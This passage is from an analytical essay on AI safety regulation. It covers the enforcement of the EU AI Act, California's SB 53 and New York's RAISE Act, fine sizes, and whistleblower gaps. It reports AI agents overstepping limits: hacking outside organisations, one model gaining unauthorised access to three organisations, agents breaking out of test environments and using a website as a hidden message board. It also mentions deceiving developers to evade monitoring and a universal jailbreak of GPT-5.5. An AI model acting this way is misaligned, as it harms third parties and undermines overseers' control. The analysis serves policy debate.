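Companies with worse emissions than others in their type of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox think that some of them wanted the programme's good name without the expense of earning it, and that nobody could stop them because there were no penalties. The peer pressure meant to keep members honest was too weak on its own.

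The comparison isn't an experiment, so some other difference between members and non-members may explain the members' slower progress. Members were larger and better known, for instance. The comparison also doesn't show that signing an accord will make AI companies do worse. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, so a careless one could go unnoticed, whereas six companies signed at the White House and reporters follow all of them. Such a small group can also monitor each other more easily.

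The AI companies' promises are weaker in one way, though, because they are harder to check. King and Lenox could find out what members had done because American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions to a public register since the late 1980s. When Wang and colleagues tried to check the promises of 2023, they had to rely on what the AI companies had chosen to publish.

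## What binding rules require and how they are enforced

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to plan for the worst dangers of their models, publish information about their safety work and report certain incidents. These duties add to the developers' voluntary promises.

The main argument for binding rules is that they change what each developer can expect from its rivals. In the two-company example, a law that punishes skipping review gives each company a reason to review and to believe that the other will. The companies also don't need an antitrust exemption, because each is obeying the law. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as saying that "even staff at AI labs feel powerless to control the pace of change". If he is right,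 stronger in-house teams won't be enough, because the pressure comes from outside the company.

Opponents reply that AI rules become outdated quickly, that regulators may lack skill or end up serving the industry, that careful countries will fall behind foreign rivals, and that companies will learn to complete the paperwork without becoming safer. The strength of these objections depends partly on what the laws require and what happens to companies that ignore them.

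### How large a fine has to be

In the example, a company that skips its review while its rival does one earns 8 instead of 6. If a regulator has probability p of catching a company that skips, and fines it F, skipping earns 8 − pF on average, which is less than 6 once pF exceeds 2. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, which is two and a half times what the company earns from the launch. If it catches half of them, a fine just above 4 is enough.

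A law with weak enforcement can be worse for a careful company than no law. If its rival skips review, a company earns 3 by skipping and 2 by reviewing, so an average penalty of 1.5 is enough to make it review. If its rival reviews, the same penalty is too small to stop it from skipping. One company therefore reviews and earns 2, while the other skips and earns an average of 6.5 after occasional fines. Without the law, both would have skipped and earned 3.

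The three laws set very different maximum fines. California's is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024, or about $1 million every 90 seconds.

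For each maximum fine, the table shows the most a company could gain from a violation and still be deterred, if it had a 10% chance of paying the fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU, developer with revenue of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million |
| EU, Alphabet at its 2024 revenue | $10.5 billion | $1.05 billion |

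Suppose launching a month early is worth $200 million to a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine would deter the developer only if the chance of having to pay it exceeded one in three. A single California fine could not deter it even if the state caught every violation.

A company could lose more than these figures show, because a court might find several violations in one launch and a public case could drive away customers and staff. The small size of the fines also matters less when anyone can see the violation. If a developer doesn't publish a safety framework, reporters will notice within days, so the company gains almost nothing by withholding it. But the fines look much too small to deter violations that happen in private, such as ignoring the framework when a launch is already late.

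### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, to reduce the risks they find, to protect the models from theft, and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

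The Act doesn't say who has to do the testing. A developer could probably comply by hiring contractors instead of keeping a standing safety team, or by using its own staff instead of an outside evaluator.

A Code of Practice sets out in more detail how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under the code, a company must make particular people responsible for managing systemic risk, overseeing that work and checking it, and give them enough resources. This requires some in-house staff, though it could be done with far fewer than OpenAI's Superalignment team once had. The company must also use a qualified independent evaluator, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none.

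The code is therefore the only text of these that comes close to requiring both kinds of review. But signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that hasn't signed still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can also order a company to reduce a risk. A Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Unlike METR, an evaluator backed by this authority wouldn't depend on companies inviting it back.

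### Europe's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. He adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Soares reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release.

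The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

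By early December 2026, the Office had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these rules, though there had been little time to build a case. So nobody yet knows how likely a violation is to lead to a fine.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report incidents narrowly. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software repository, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempt. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but had filed no incident report about RubyGems. The article adds that OpenAI also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

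The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and does little damage may not qualify, even if the same weakness could cause a disaster next time. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

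Lawyers also disagree about whether the Office can act against a model that is still in testing. The Commission says the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be put on the market, so the EU had no product to recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut a model down and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators could instead require measures such as cutting off internet access until the company has solved the problem.

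### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It would not cover the health chatbot's dialect gap, though other laws on medical products or discrimination might.

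A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous, how it reviews that judgement before a release or extensive internal use, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how its internal governance ensures this happens. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

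The company can probably comply without an outside evaluator if it says it used none. It doesn't need a separate safety team either. It could buy assessments from contractors and leave governance to a few managers, as long as someone carried out the framework and dealt with incidents.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework says that an outside evaluator will test every new model for biological risks, skipping that test becomes a violation. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to write vaguely, since a company can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" something. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded were already vague about drastic steps such as pausing.

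SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training in February 2026. It didn't prevent the change, and Anthropic had published its reasons anyway.

The honesty provisions may be the most useful to outside researchers. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer must not make them about whether it follows its framework. When a developer redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check a redaction later, which METR's readers can't do.

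Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Evaluators have struggled to publish this information. The law exempts the summaries from public disclosure, but state officials will at least know what the company concluded.

SB 53 requires developers to report only some incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack to California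 only if its agents' behaviour counted as that kind of deception.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely, often word for word. But it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. Large developers will fund a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

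| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; the code adds named responsibilities | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Same, described in detail |
| Outside evaluation | Optional under the Act; normally required by the code | Describe how it is used and how far it went | Same |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
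| Could a company comply with no in-house team? | Probably under the Act; no under the code | Probably, if somebody carries out the framework | Probably, on the same condition |
| Could it comply with no outside evaluator? | Yes under the Act; only in exceptional cases under the code | Probably | Probably |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Requests for information, no announced fine | No publicly known penalty | None, because enforcement hasn't begun |

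### The audits that California dropped

California has twice come close to requiring outside audits. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers undergo an independent audit every year. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would also have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum fine would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

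An earlier draft of SB 53 also required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law left this requirement out. It would have started only in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. If a company publishes a good framework but quietly ignores part of it, these sources may not reveal that for years. Audits would deter this more than doubling a $1 million fine would, because they would raise the chance of getting caught. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026, supporters of auditing backed an Illinois bill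 that would build on the California and New York laws by having someone verify that companies follow their safety policies.

### Protection for employees who report

Until there are audits, employees are the most likely source of evidence that a company has broken its own rules. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Employees who win a retaliation suit can recover their attorneys' fees, according to the National Law Review.

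Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That includes many people on the teams that companies have closed. It may not include an engineer who works on training speed and notices that a grader can see a model's reasoning. Existing California law protects employees more generally when they report a suspected violation of the law, so the engineer might have no protection if she reported something dangerous but legal.

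The law also protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, the safety researcher who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, might therefore have had no claim under SB 53 for those conversations, even if he was a covered employee. We can't tell without knowing what he shared and whether he also reported it to someone the law lists.

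This gap is awkward now that companies are inviting evaluators in. The legislature could close it by adding evaluators who work under an agreement with the company, since they already have a duty to protect its secrets.

New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive now covers violations of the AI Act, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a tool for receiving reports. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but if fired for doing so might struggle to be reinstated under European law.

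### What Washington does without a licensing law

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. Government testing before release has mostly depended on the companies' cooperation, and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version to confirm the fix. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision.

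His criticism doesn't show that the repair failed. OpenAI said its other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. It also monitors users and bans some accounts. UK AISI, which had found the fault and was well placed to check the repair, had no power to delay the release until it could do so.

Two months later, the US government began to act much more forcefully. President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's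 request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Losing its best models for 19 days probably cost Anthropic far more than the largest fine under SB 53 would have. The government can also use this power before a release, when a developer has the most to lose from a delay. This makes it a much stronger deterrent than anything in the state laws.

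Enforcement does less to improve review when companies don't know how to avoid it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, an article in The Information, reported in November that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. If a developer doesn't know which tests matter, it may decide that a good relationship with officials is worth more than another month of testing. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the government treats companies alike. Anthropic, for example, was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Published criteria would make it easier to tell whether a decision about the company was based on safety or politics.

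### Whether the objections hold

The worry that rules will age quickly is well supported. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that most standards for managing AI's risks predate frontier models, and that researchers still lack a stable consensus on how to manage those risks. A legislator who wrote a detailed list of tests in 2024 would probably not have included one for agents that leave each other messages in a software store.

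California and New York dealt with this by making each company write its own framework and review it every year. Such a law can last longer because it contains few technical details, but it lets each company choose how strict its own duties are. A regulator that can update the requirements avoids some of this problem. New York's new office must recommend changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

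Regulators also need people who can understand the companies' answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is little more than one person per company that received a request for information, while METR has six people at Anthropic alone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political backing.

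A regulator with too few experts will tend to depend on the companies' own explanations, which is one way an industry captures its regulator. An industry can also do so by obtaining rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The California and New York laws largely avoid this second problem, because most of their duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

The concern that binding rules would help foreign competitors catch up is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. A law that added a month of review to every American release would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The delay could be shorter if evaluators worked during training, as Apollo Research proposes. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so DeepSeek would gain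 no advantage over OpenAI there. But the EU would find it much harder to learn what a Chinese company did with a model it used only in China.

However, the objection is stronger against possible future laws than against current ones. SB 53 doesn't require a month of review or any other delay. A developer that already publishes a framework and a system card has little extra work to do.

That makes the last objection, box-ticking, the most serious for the existing state laws. A company can publish every document on time without learning anything new about its models. Requiring an outside audit doesn't solve this by itself, as the false pollution reports in Gujarat showed. The AI Office could check companies' reports by testing a few models itself and comparing the results. It has the power to do this, but 36 people couldn't do it often.

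### The lawsuit and the next Congress

Some critics have gone to court instead of waiting for stronger laws. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, an article in Claims Journal, reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

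A court order could stop a company more effectively than any fine in the state laws. But private plaintiffs who sue under California's unfair competition law generally must show they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm hasn't happened yet. The suit could also discourage candid warnings. If these become evidence against the companies that give them, lawyers will advise executives to give fewer, and may want system cards to be more guarded too.

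Congress could set clearer rules. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress could use subpoenas to obtain some of what embedded evaluators can't publish, including the internal safety warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed. Passing a law will be harder. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged in November that strong legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need President Trump's signature.

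A bill introduced before the election suggests what Democrats may propose. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it in September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the fines ran for 30 days, a developer that skipped a month-long review would owe at most $7.5 million. If it had only a 10% chance of having to pay, the fine would deter it only when it stood to gain less than $750,000. If the fines instead ran until the company did the review, a year's delay would cost about $91 million. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

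A federal law could also weaken the current rules by replacing state laws with milder ones. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, said in April that he was close to releasing a proposal that would override state laws on AI. If Congress passed such a law without requiring developers to report incidents, American developers could no longer have to meet the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines and could again decide for themselves what to tell the government.
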